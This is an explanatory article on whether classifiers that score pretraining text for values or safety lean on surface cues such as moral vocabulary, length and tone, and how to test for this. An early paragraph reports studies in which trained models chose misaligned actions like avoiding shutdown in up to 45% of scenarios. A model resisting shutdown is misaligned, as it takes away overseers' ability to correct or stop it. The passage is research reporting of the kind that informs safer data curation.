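# Surface shortcuts in document value scoring: moral vocabulary, length, tone and polish

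## What is a document value score, and what counts as a shortcut in one?

A document value score is a number that rates the values, ethics or safety of what a whole document expresses. Developers of large language models use these scores to choose training text for new models. Most of a model's learning happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it is trained to predict the next word across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from web pages. Nobody can read that much text, so another model rates it. A scorer that responds to words about honesty will accept a page that is full of them but teaches its readers to cheat.

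Developers want such scores because pretraining text seems to affect how a model later behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on corpora that differed only in their material about AI systems, then asked each model to choose between an action its developers would want and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 45% of scenarios. The rate was 31% for a model trained after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI (9.30% of the pretraining data), and 9% for one trained on unfiltered web text plus about 1% synthetic documents on well-behaved AI systems. A blocklist works by matching terms, so a developer who wants to select documents by what they convey needs a way to score their content.

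### From rubric to threshold

The usual way of producing the ratings comes from scoring documents for educational value. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of a 15-trillion-token web corpus called FineWeb. It used a rubric, a set of written instructions that defines each score, in this case from 0 to 5 for educational value. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta, applied the rubric to 500,000 samples from the corpus. Hugging Face then used those scores to train a distilled classifier, a small model that reproduces a large model's scores with little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. The classifier is mainly an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A single added layer turns the list into a score, and Hugging Face trained only that layer on Llama's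 ratings. It then set a threshold of 3, keeping documents that scored at least that high and dropping the rest, which was 92% of the dataset.

At that threshold the classifier reached an F1 of 82% on samples held out of training. F1 combines the share of the right documents that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right. Here, Llama's scores determine which documents are right, so if Llama overrates a certain kind of prose, a classifier that copies this bias gets a higher F1.

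In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) call this pipeline the dominant one since 2024, but object that its single score combines qualities that don't always occur together. They give the example of legal analysis, which may get a low educational score because it lacks classroom structure, even when it contains a lot of reasoning. A single score for "safety" has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree.

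Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, carried the method over to safety. Their rubric also runs from 0 to 5, but upwards means worse: 0 is fit for all audiences, 3 covers things like prejudiced remarks and moderate violence, and 5 is for hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal acts. An OpenAI model supplied the reference scores (GPT-4 according to the abstract, GPT-4o-mini according to the methods section). Two scorers then rate each document. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model prompted with the rubric; the other is a distilled classifier. The classifier can take in only a limited stretch of text, so it scores a long document in chunks and the highest chunk counts. The document's final score is again the higher of the two:

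score(d) = max( prompted model(d), max over chunks of classifier(chunk) )

When training its larger classifiers, the team also weighted mistakes on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as mistakes on safe ones. All of these choices favor catching harmful pages over avoiding false alarms, and the team says it prefers this.

A document with a high score may also be rewritten rather than deleted. Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational style. It turned those with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned the dialogues into moral lessons. They measured how often attacks got a harmful answer out of a model after further, innocuous training on mathematics problems. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on the raw data. Deletion alone, which kept only documents with a score of 0, raised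 it to 43.8%, while adding all the rewritten material brought it down to 20.0%. In a pipeline like this, a harmless article mistakenly given a 4 would be turned into a refusal dialogue rather than just deleted.

Later projects have reused both the classifier and its rubric. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the safety classifier from Maini's team over roughly 500 million documents and treated every document scoring 3 or above as harmful. These documents contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the corpus. One comparison model did not learn from them. The main models did, but with short first-person moral reflections inserted into the text, and with reflections also inserted into an equal quantity of benign documents. A small classifier from an earlier project therefore determined which documents counted as harmful throughout the experiment.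 *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same rubric without the distillation step, prompting Qwen 3 8B to score every document in the training set directly.

### Surface, substance and error

A surface feature is a property of a text's wording or form that can change while its content stays the same. Examples are length, vocabulary, tone and register (the variety of language suited to a situation, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a sermon). The substance is what the document says, recommends or shows people doing. A scorer takes a shortcut when it relies on a surface feature that usually accompanies the substance, so the score goes wrong when a document has one without the other.

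A classifier can learn a shortcut from the mix of documents it is trained on. For the distilled classifier in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues combined 30,000 FineWeb documents, most of them harmless, with 3,000 posts from the message board 4chan, 3,000 toxic comments from the public Jigsaw dataset, and 3,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech. In that mixture, crude forum talk tends to have high harm scores and edited web prose tends to score 0. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by detecting the style of a forum post, whatever the post says. ToxiGen probably weakens this shortcut a little, since much of its hate speech is implicit. It is unclear whether the finished classifier learned the shortcut. The team's accuracy figures can't settle this, because they measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores on held-out documents, where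 style and harm presumably still go together.

People tend to use "bias" for three different claims about a scorer. Let s(c, f) be the score that a document with substance c and surface feature f receives, and let r(c, f) be the score it would receive if the rubric were applied correctly.

- **Correlation.** Across a corpus, s and f rise and fall together.
- **Causation.** With the substance held fixed, a change in the feature changes the score: s(c, f₁) ≠ s(c, f₀).
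- **Error.** The score changes by an amount that the rubric does not warrant: s(c, f₁) − s(c, f₀) differs from r(c, f₁) − r(c, f₀).

A correlation between moral vocabulary and high scores is easy to find but proves little. Decent documents may contain more moral words, and if they do, even a perfect scorer would show the correlation. To test whether the words raise the score, someone has to change them and score the documents again. Whether any such effect is an error depends on what the rubric calls for, which has to be decided rather than measured.

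FineWeb-Edu shows why the last step matters. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) finds that web documents score higher after they are rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, which is evidence that the style causes the higher scores. But the educational rubric, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces almost unchanged, reserves its fourth point for texts with a "clear and consistent writing style". Some of the rise is therefore what Hugging Face asked for. If that criterion is a poor one, the fault lies with the rubric, and a scorer that followed the rubric more closely would not correct it.

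The safety rubric of Maini and colleagues also scores surface features. Mild profanity is worth 1 point and strong profanity or slurs 4, so a scorer should react to swear words to some extent. Medical advice without a disclaimer is worth 2, so a stock sentence at the foot of a page can properly change the score. The scorer must also take tone into account. By contrast, the prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a model rate web documents for harmful content "regardless of tone or theme". A scorer that marks a page down for its menacing tone may therefore be right under the first prompt but wrong under the second.

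A surface cue can be legitimate evidence of a document's value. Idahl and colleagues' annotation manual, for example, offers counts of certain words and structures per thousand tokens to help judge how much reasoning a document contains. A cue can be legitimate even when the rubric doesn't mention it, because some texts leave their substance unclear. If a forum post breaks off after two sentences of abuse, the abuse is the best guide to what the rest was like, and a sensible human rater would use it. The cue becomes a shortcut when the text given to the scorer makes the substance clear but the score follows the cue anyway.

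### Four passages about a mechanic

Suppose a rubric gives 5 to a passage in which people treat each other decently and 0 to one that shows mistreatment without any objection. (Higher is better here, unlike on the safety scale above.) The four invented passages below cover each combination of conduct (decent or not) and moral vocabulary (present or absent). Each has 32 words, so length cannot explain any difference in their scores.

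| Passage | Text | Score by conduct | Score by moral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised honesty | Honesty is a duty. The brakes were sound, so Dana told the old man to keep his money and handed back the keys. It was the right and fair thing to do. | 5 | 5 |
| Plain honesty | It was a Tuesday. The brakes were sound, so Dana told the old man to keep his money and handed back the keys. The next car in was an old blue van. | 5 | 0 |
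| Praised cheating | Honesty is a duty. The brakes were sound, but Dana told the old man they were failing and charged him four hundred dollars. It was the right and fair thing to do. | 0 | 5 |
| Plain cheating | It was a Tuesday. The brakes were sound, but Dana told the old man they were failing and charged him four hundred dollars. The next car in was an old blue van. | 0 | 0 |

A scorer that relies on words such as "honesty", "duty", "right" and "fair", the kind of vocabulary that moral foundations dictionaries list by theme, will keep a document that praises honesty and reject one that describes cheating in plain words. Both results are right only by luck, because the scorer also rejects documents that describe honesty in plain words and keeps those that praise cheating in moral terms.

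How well the word-driven scorer does in a validation test depends on the corpus. If 45 of every hundred passages resemble praised honesty, 45 resemble plain cheating, and only 5 resemble each of the other two kinds, the scorer is right 90% of the time without having learned anything about conduct. It fails on the two rare kinds, and a random sample contains few of them, so a test for shortcuts has to seek out such passages or write them.

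Real scorers will rarely be as crude as that. One might instead give praised honesty 5, plain honesty 3, praised cheating 2 and plain cheating 0. On average, decent conduct then adds 3 points (4 against 1) and moral vocabulary adds 2 (3.5 against 1.5). Yet with a threshold of 3, this scorer makes no mistakes, because it keeps both honest passages and drops both dishonest ones. A threshold of 4 would also drop plain honesty, and a threshold of 2 would also keep praised cheating. The same shortcut can therefore be harmless in one pipeline and cause errors in another, so the size of its effect on the score isn't enough to predict how many documents a developer will wrongly keep or discard.

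The closing sentence of the praised passages expresses a judgement as well as adding moral words, which complicates both this example and real tests. After the honest deed, it adds a little approval of honesty, and a scorer might fairly give some credit for that. After the swindle, it endorses the swindle, which if anything makes the passage worse. A higher score for praised honesty than for plain honesty is therefore open to argument, but a higher score for praised cheating than for plain cheating can't be defended in the same way.

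Builders of safety guards, the classifiers that screen users' requests to a chatbot, already write training examples on this principle. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a "keyword-shortcut failure mode" in which a guard blocks every request that mentions chlorine gas or suicide, including those from students, journalists and people in distress. To fix this, it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that keeps the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary, and changes only the intent. Text that praises honesty and text that praises cheating form the same kind of pair.

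### The state of the direct evidence

Developers of scorers that rate pretraining documents for values have published rubrics, accuracy figures and lists of mistakes. As of October 2026, though, nobody appears to have published a test of such a scorer for shortcuts, such as one that changes the wording of documents while keeping their substance and measures how far the scores move.

The closest examples are a few mistakes that Maini and colleagues print, and their causes are hard to determine. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to a cheerful article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article opens with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire and calls the sun a glowing ball that sends out radiation, so those words probably caused the score. But Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 for "illegal activity" to a page of kindergarten Christmas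 worksheets that contains no alarming words, so some errors happen simply because the model is weak. The team used a larger Qwen model as its final scorer instead of either of these, but it also gave positive scores to pages that deserved 0.

Firmer evidence has to come from similar kinds of scorer, some closer than others. Educational-quality filters are probably the best guide to the distilled classifier because they rate the same sort of web page. The safety annotations in *Safety Pretraining* even began from the FineWeb subset used for the educational annotations. These filters can show whether a small classifier picks up form along with content. For example, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a quality classifier that seems to favour shorter texts. But their rubrics have nothing to do with morals, so they can't show how such a classifier treats moral words.

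Moral-content classifiers, by contrast, address the right subject but perform a different task. For instance, *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prompts language models to identify the morals and values in a text. A model can correctly identify a passage as being about fairness without assessing whether anyone in it behaves fairly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, 2026) examines models' internal responses, separating those to moral content from those to the word "morally". It uses short phrases, whereas a value scorer would have to score whole documents.

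Model judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare texts, resemble the prompted half of the pipeline. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they mark down informal language in students' work even when told not to, which is a reason to doubt that telling a judge to ignore tone is enough. Reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses numerically, resemble the pipeline less. Both kinds of model usually rate answers to someone's question, which web pages rarely are.

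The missing test would not be hard to run. Maini and colleagues have released their classifier, and EPFL DLAB, the Lausanne laboratory behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, has released the safety scores for its corpus, so anyone could correlate those scores with word counts. Testing for causation would take more work, because it would require rewriting a sample of the documents, checking that their substance had not changed, and running the classifier again.

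## How closely can a word list reproduce a model's value score?

The simplest test for a shortcut is to count the moral words in each document and see how well the counts predict the model's score. This prediction is a lexical baseline, meaning a score computed from words alone. If it matches the model's score almost perfectly, the model is scoring documents much as a word counter would. If the match is loose, the model's score also reflects something the word counts don't capture, which could be judgement or noise.

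### The dictionaries

The best-known lists come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It sorts moral concerns into five themes, each paired with its opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) notes that the theory describes these intuitions without judging their moral worth. A dictionary based on it therefore measures which themes a text touches, so a text that recommends fraud can still register under fairness.

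Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compare the three lists that researchers use most.

| Dictionary | How its makers chose the words | Size | Usual score for a theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD, 2012) | Its authors wrote 325 entries, mostly word beginnings such as "venerat-"; other researchers later expanded these into whole words | 591 words | Matching words divided by all words |
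| MFD 2.0 (2019) | Its authors wrote a starting list for each theme, had software find words of similar meaning, and checked the results by hand | 2,104 words | Matching words divided by all words |
| Extended MFD (eMFD, 2021) | Online annotators highlighted the parts of 1,010 news articles that expressed a given theme | 3,270 words, each with five weights | Sum of weights divided by matching words |

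For the first two lists, let L be the words filed under one theme and n the number of words in document d. The raw count and the rate per word are

count(d) = number of words in d that belong to L

rate(d) = count(d) / n

The eMFD replaces membership with a weight between 0 and 1, which is how often annotators highlighted the word when they were looking for that theme. "Suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care, because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32% of the times they saw it. The score for a theme is then

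eMFD(d) = (sum of the theme's weights over all matching words in d) / (number of matching words in d)

The formula averages the scores of the matching words, so it gives little information about how many there are. If "suffer" were the only matching word in a thousand-word manual, the manual would score 0.32 for care, the same as a short lament that used the word ten times and contained no other matching words. A baseline that uses the eMFD should therefore also include a rate per word of text.

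The original MFD lists both "honesty" and "fair" under fairness, so the mechanic passage that praises honesty and the one that praises cheating each have a count of 2 and a rate of about 6%.

The lists overlap little. Only 281 words appear in both the MFD and its second version, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither. Chen and colleagues use a set of 88 words common to all three lists. Some entries are poor indicators of morality in web pages. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority, "mother" under care, "wife" under loyalty and "organic" under sanctity, so a family blog or a seed catalogue can contain many "moral" words without making moral judgments. The eMFD's weights come from news coverage, mostly political, which is probably why "throwing" ranks high for both authority and fairness.

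Nguyen's team also merged virtue words with vice words, so that "compassion" and "cruel" both count towards care. Merging them suits a study of which themes people discuss. But a value-scoring rubric may reward compassion and penalize cruelty, so the baseline should count the two sets separately.

### Counts, rates and length

A more basic flaw of raw counts is that they rise with the length of the text. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The correlation between a post's length and the number of dictionary words in it was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. Length therefore accounts for about 96% of the variation in the eMFD count (0.98 squared).

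Many model judges give higher scores to longer documents. If a value scorer had this bias, raw counts of moral words would predict its scores well even if moral vocabulary had no effect on them, because longer documents contain more of these words. When Nguyen and colleagues divided the dictionary scores by length, the strong correlations disappeared. The baseline should therefore use the rate of moral words and include length as a separate variable.

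Rates are unreliable for short texts, though. One moral word in a 32-word passage gives a rate of 3%, but a synonym that isn't on the list would give 0%. Even in longer texts, a single word can decide the result if any match is enough. One 140-word post in the Reddit sample counted as being about authority because it contained "refuse" once.

### How far models beat the lists

A word list that reproduced a model's score exactly would agree with human labels as well as the model does. Comparing word lists and models on human-labelled text therefore gives a first indication of how much the lists leave out. The models in these comparisons are moral-content classifiers rather than value scorers.

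Mformer is a set of five such classifiers, one per theme. Nguyen and colleagues made them by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 87,135 labelled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text with the theme above a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. On held-out texts from the same sources, Mformer scored 0.83 to 0.85, and a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, scored 0.76 to 0.81. All three dictionaries scored lower than both, though each newer list tended to improve on the one before. On a separate collection of short moral rules, word counts often did only slightly better than chance, while Mformer scored between 0.70 and 0.80.

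The choice between a list and a classifier can also change what a study concludes. An earlier analysis of the Reddit forum used MFD 2.0 and found that every theme except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty was prominent. Posts about family are bound to contain words like "mother", "father" and "wife", which may explain part of the difference.

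Prompted models have since done better than Mformer on unfamiliar text. In *MoVa*, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, to label all five themes in a single prompt. Mformer did better on the kinds of text it was trained on, but the prompted model was significantly better across four other datasets and had the highest AUC of the methods compared in 12 of 20 cases.

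The gap is sometimes small. Chen and colleagues also tested 2,436 paragraphs of ethnography, labelled for seven forms of cooperation such as reciprocity and heroism. A word-count method with a purpose-built dictionary came close to the prompted model. For heroism, both had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88, and for reciprocity the word counts had 0.81 and the model 0.85. These paragraphs average 96 words, compared with 27 for Mformer's training texts, so a list has more words to match. Web documents are longer still, so lists might do better on them than the results for tweets suggest. But most of the seven labels are rare (fairness occurs in only seven paragraphs), so small differences between the methods mean little.

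None of these comparisons measures how well a list predicts the model's own output. Two methods can have the same AUC and make different mistakes.

### Learned word weights

A dictionary treats every word on its list alike, and the eMFD's weights come from one set of news articles. A fairer baseline learns how much each word should count. Chen and colleagues built something close to this in LexLLM, which combines a word-based classifier with a language model. For each theme, the word-based part notes which MFD 2.0 words are present in a text and computes

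p_words = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, each w is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average of this probability and the one from the prompted model:

p = λ · p_words + (1 − λ) · p_model

Chen and colleagues fitted the word weights to human labels and chose λ to maximize AUC.

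For authority, even the largest weights are modest: "respect" (0.326), "police" (0.197) and "obey" (0.167). With b at −1.344, a text with no listed words gets a probability of 21%, and one that contains all three gets 34%. For care, the word "empathy" (1.632) alone raises the probability from 30% to 68%.

Some learned weights correct the dictionary. MFD 2.0 lists swear words under sanctity, presumably as signs of degradation, but several of them have negative weights, meaning that their presence makes the theme less likely. "Disease", one of the 88 words on which all three dictionaries agree, also has a negative weight. Other weights look like accidents of the training texts. "Steal" is strong evidence of fairness as a theme (1.395), yet "stealing" is evidence against it (−0.285). Such weights should be checked on a second sample before anyone uses them to explain what a scorer responds to.

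It is also easy to overestimate the words' influence from λ, because p_words varies over a narrow range. For authority, λ is 0.735, but adding "respect", "police" and "obey" to a text raises the combined score by only 0.10. Moving the language model's probability from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.265.

LexLLM beat the plain prompt in only 4 of 15 tests (five themes in each of three datasets), and overall it had no significant advantage. Setting λ to 0 would have produced the same score as the plain prompt, so the words must have looked useful in training but didn't help in most of the tests.

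In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) got a similar result with a different theory of values and a different kind of model. They trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, to detect 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, humility and societal security. They used 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, about 86% of them machine-translated into English. The text-only classifier had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the 19 values) of 0.315. Adding word counts from LIWC-22, a commercial dictionary of psychological categories, gave 0.320, and adding a dictionary of moral justification gave 0.316. They trained each version three times from different random starting points, and LIWC-22 lowered the score in at least one of the three, so its gain can't be distinguished from chance.

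The experiment can't rule out that the classifier depends on value words, because DeBERTa already receives the whole sentence, including any words on the lists. If it had learned only to count those words, giving it the counts again would have changed nothing. The result shows that the lists added little the classifier could use beyond the text itself. Yeste and Rosso also note that the two values it detects best, protection of nature and tradition, are the ones with the most distinctive vocabulary. The same objection applies to LexLLM. Measuring how much of a model's score comes down to words requires predicting the score from the words alone.

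In the study, replacing the text-only classifier's 0.5 probability threshold for assigning a value with one tuned on separate data raised its macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315, more than six times the gain from LIWC-22. If a developer compares which documents a scorer and a word list would keep, each therefore needs its own tuned threshold, or the list may look worse than it is.

### The regression test

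The direct test first measures how much of the score the words can predict, then checks whether the rest of the score is useful.

For the first stage, a developer runs the scorer on a large random sample of documents and fits a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁·(rate of care-virtue words) + β₂·(rate of care-vice words) + … + γ·sentiment + δ·log(length) + error

There are ten moral-word rates, a virtue rate and a vice rate for each of the five themes. Sentiment, the balance of positive and negative words, needs a separate term because words like "kind" and "cruel" are emotional as well as moral. Length is entered as a logarithm because an extra hundred words probably matters more in a short document than in a long one.

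The developer then applies the fitted formula to documents it has not seen and computes

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean)

An R² of 1 means the formula predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. Measuring R² on unseen documents is essential if each of 2,000 dictionary words has its own learned weight, because a formula that flexible can fit chance patterns. Pages from one website should all go into the same half of the split, because otherwise the formula can succeed by recognizing words that the site uses often.

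Suppose, with invented numbers, that held-out R² is 0.04 using length alone, 0.15 using length and sentiment, and 0.36 after adding the ten moral-word rates. The moral-word rates would then add 0.21, a substantial improvement over length and sentiment. The correlation between the lexical score (the formula's prediction) and the model's score would be about 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

The second stage needs human ratings for a smaller set of documents, made with the same rubric. The question is whether, among documents with the same lexical score, those that the model scores higher are also those that people rate higher. The partial correlation measures this:

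r(human, model | words) = (r_HM − r_HW · r_MW) / √((1 − r_HW²)(1 − r_MW²))

Here H is the human rating, M the model's score and W the lexical score. Two invented scorers both have an R² of 0.36, so r_MW is 0.6 for each, and the first stage can't distinguish them. In both cases r_HW is 0.5. Scorer A correlates with the human ratings at 0.70, which gives a partial correlation of 0.58 after controlling for W. Scorer B correlates at 0.32, which gives 0.03. Scorer A therefore contains a lot of information about the human ratings that the word list lacks, but B contains almost none, and the developer would do better to use the word list than B.

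### What a high or low R² can mean

When decent documents use more moral words, a word list can predict even a perfect scorer's output with a high R². We can calculate how high using the four mechanic passages. The table gives the R² from predicting each scorer's output using only whether a passage contains moral words, for two invented corpora. The first is the earlier mixture of 45% praised honesty, 45% plain cheating and 5% of each other kind. In the second, all four kinds are equally common.

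| Scorer | R² where words and conduct usually agree | R² where all four kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Follows conduct only | 0.64 | 0 |
| Gives 3 points for conduct and 2 for moral words | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Follows moral words only | 1 | 1 |

In the first corpus, word rates predict a scorer's scores with an R² of 0.64 even when the scorer uses no shortcut, so a model's R² means little until the developer fits the same word rates to the human ratings. If those ratings are accurate and also give an R² of 0.64, then 0.64 for the model is no cause for concern, but 0.86 is.

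A low R² does not rule out a lexical shortcut, because the scorer may simply be noisy. If two runs of it on the same documents correlate at only 0.5, no formula can be expected to predict a single run with an R² above 0.5, so a lexical R² of 0.3 would be 60% of what is achievable. Even a scorer that returns the same score on every run can be arbitrary in this way, and rewording its prompt is one way to check. When Chen and colleagues reworded their prompt, AUC changed by at most 0.01. That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but individual documents can swap ranks without changing AUC, so the test should compare scores document by document.

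A low R² may also reflect a poor word list. The dictionaries overlap so little that a low R² with one is weak evidence about the others, and learned weights are worth trying before drawing a conclusion. Letting the formula use every word in the language would raise R² further, but it would no longer test moral vocabulary alone, since words like "church" or "brakes" reveal a document's topic. Zangari and colleagues also note that word lists often miss moral judgements that depend on context.

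A baseline that uses only word rates across the whole document can also miss a shortcut. The distilled classifier in *Safety Pretraining* gives a document the score of its highest-scoring chunk, so one paragraph of slurs could decide the score of a ten-thousand-word document while barely changing its overall rate of vice words. For a scorer like this, the baseline should also include the highest rate of vice words in any chunk.

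A scorer can pass the second stage and still give undeserved credit for moral words, because this stage only shows whether the score captures something beyond those words. The scorer that awards 3 points for conduct and 2 for moral words passes, for example. To detect the 2 points, the developer has to reverse the regression and predict the model's score from the human rating and the moral words together. With perfect human ratings, this regression recovers the 3 and the 2 exactly.

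Human ratings of moral text are far from perfect. Nguyen and colleagues attribute some of Mformer's apparent errors to label noise, citing a rule against fighting in an unjust war that has no fairness label. Even modest noise can make a scorer appear to use moral words when it doesn't. If raters mislabel 10% of passages at random in the corpus where words and conduct usually agree, the regression attributes 2.4 points to moral words for the scorer that follows conduct only. This happens because the words contain information about conduct that is missing from the faulty ratings.

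The error disappears in the corpus where all four kinds of passage are equally common, because moral words there don't predict conduct. But to collect such a sample from real documents, the same raters would have to find the rare kinds. In the first corpus, half of the passages they labelled as decent conduct without moral words would actually be plain cheating.

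## Do scorers react to moral words rather than moral content?

A scorer that relies on moral words can raise a false alarm by reacting to those words when the moral substance is missing, as it would with the mechanic passage that praises cheating. It can also miss moral substance that a writer has put in ordinary words. A regression on word counts doesn't distinguish these errors, but they do different damage. On a safety scale, false alarms might remove court reports and histories of slavery from the training data, while misses might leave in a friendly guide to overcharging pensioners.

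Most of the evidence concerns moral-content classifiers, which identify the morals in a text without rating it. If such a classifier misses an unstated moral point, a value scorer built on a similar model could well miss it too. A classifier's false alarms are less direct evidence about scorers, because a scorer can detect moral words and still give the document the right score.

### Moral content in ordinary words

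A test for misses needs texts that express a moral concern without moral vocabulary. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) includes labels for such texts. It contains 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums. At least three trained annotators read each comment and marked which moral foundations it expressed and whether it did so explicitly or implicitly. An explicit expression uses a word that clearly belongs to the foundation, in its moral sense, while an implicit one conveys the concern in other ways. For example, a fan who vows to stick with his team whether it wins or loses every game expresses loyalty without using that word or a similar one.

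The coding guide also warns that a moral word may have no moral meaning in context. "Fairly" is a moral word in a plea to treat everyone fairly, but in "fairly universal protocol" it only means "rather".

With these labels, a developer could measure a scorer's miss rate separately for explicit and implicit comments. A scorer that depends on vocabulary would do much worse on the implicit ones. It would probably still do somewhat better on this corpus than on ordinary Reddit comments, which contain less moral vocabulary. Moral content was too rare for random sampling, so Trager and colleagues drew half of the comments from the top 5% on a measure of similarity to moral seed words.

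*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a narrower task, recognizing moralizations, which it defines as arguments that use a moral value to support a demand. The demand can be implicit. For example, someone who writes that women still earn less than men, even though the constitution guarantees equality, is calling for equal pay without saying so. The team searched German parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports and four other genres for short passages containing at least one of about 3,000 moral words. Annotators then decided which passages were moralizations.

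The team gave the task to five language models: Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran each model with seven prompts, ranging from a bare instruction to a version of the annotation manual. For the error analysis, they compared the models' answers on 150 passages with the majority vote of five people.

Across the 35 combinations of model and prompt, the models missed a moralization 85 times. In 51 of those cases they failed to recognize the demand, and 43 of the 51 demands were implicit. Implicit demands make up 47% of all demands in the corpus, so about 24 of the 51 would have been implicit if both kinds were equally easy to spot. Many of the missed passages describe a bad state of affairs without calling for anyone to change it.

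The figure of 43 is less reliable than it looks, because a few difficult passages may account for most of the misses. Each passage can produce up to 35, one for each combination. The team also found its passages by searching for moral words, so every passage contains at least one. The models therefore missed unstated demands, not moral content without moral vocabulary. The result still matters for value scores, since many documents recommend a way of behaving without saying "should".

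### Two papers that disagree about misses

Estimates of how often models miss moral content vary widely, even between two papers by the same researchers. In July 2025, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reported that prompted models often overlook it. The study asked several Anthropic and OpenAI models which of the five moral foundations appeared in tweets and Reddit comments. GPT-4o-mini missed 90% of the Reddit comments labelled as being about sanctity, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70%. A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reported that models missed 19.4% of moral content, averaged over three models and three collections of text, while individual human annotators missed 52.7%. The models gave somewhat more false alarms than the annotators (16.1% against 10.1%).

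Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collection of Reddit comments, so their results for that model are easy to compare.

| Foundation | Missed, July paper | Missed, August paper | False alarms, July paper | False alarms, August paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
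| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

The miss rates fall sharply, while the false-alarm rates change much less. This is most likely because the model gave broadly similar answers in both papers and the labels changed.

In *The Moral Gap*, a comment counts as expressing a foundation if any annotator said so. *Beyond Human Judgment* instead estimates how reliable each annotator is and weighs the answers accordingly:

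P(moral | answers) ∝ P(moral) × product over annotators of P(annotator's answer | moral)

Suppose that 10% of comments really express a given foundation (an invented figure), that three people read each comment, and that they make errors at the average human rates above. If exactly one of the three flags a comment, the probability that it expresses the foundation is

(0.1 × 0.473 × 0.527²) / (0.1 × 0.473 × 0.527² + 0.9 × 0.101 × 0.899²) ≈ 0.15

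The July rule treats this comment as moral, so it counts a model's "no" as a miss, but under the August method that answer is probably right. If two of the three flag the comment, the probability that it is moral rises to 0.59.

The prompts also differed, but they can't explain much of the gap. Skórski and Landowska wrote a second prompt for the July paper that encouraged models to find more moral content, and Claude Sonnet 4 still missed 60.5% of the sanctity comments with it. Such a prompt mostly lowers the threshold for flagging a comment. It cut Claude Sonnet 3.7's misses on comments with any moral content from 18.4% to 1.7%, but the model then flagged 79.3% of the comments without any, up from 37.4%.

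The papers also compare the models with different baselines. The July paper used a DeBERTa classifier trained on labels made by the same any-annotator rule, so the classifier could learn how readily that rule assigns a label. On Reddit comments about care, it had an F1 of 0.71, against 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4. A version of DeBERTa trained on the other collection scored about the same as Claude (0.615 against 0.613), which suggests that the first classifier led on care because it had trained on the same collection. The August paper used individual annotators, who are cautious and miss a lot.

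The August labels seem more sensible, since one person's flag is weak evidence. But that method treats the model as one more annotator, so the model's own answers help set the labels used to grade it. In the example above, a "yes" from a model with the paper's average error rates would raise the probability from 15% to 47%, and a "no" would cut it to 4%. Human annotators benefit in the same way, so the comparison between people and models may be fair, but the 8% miss rate for sanctity is probably too low.

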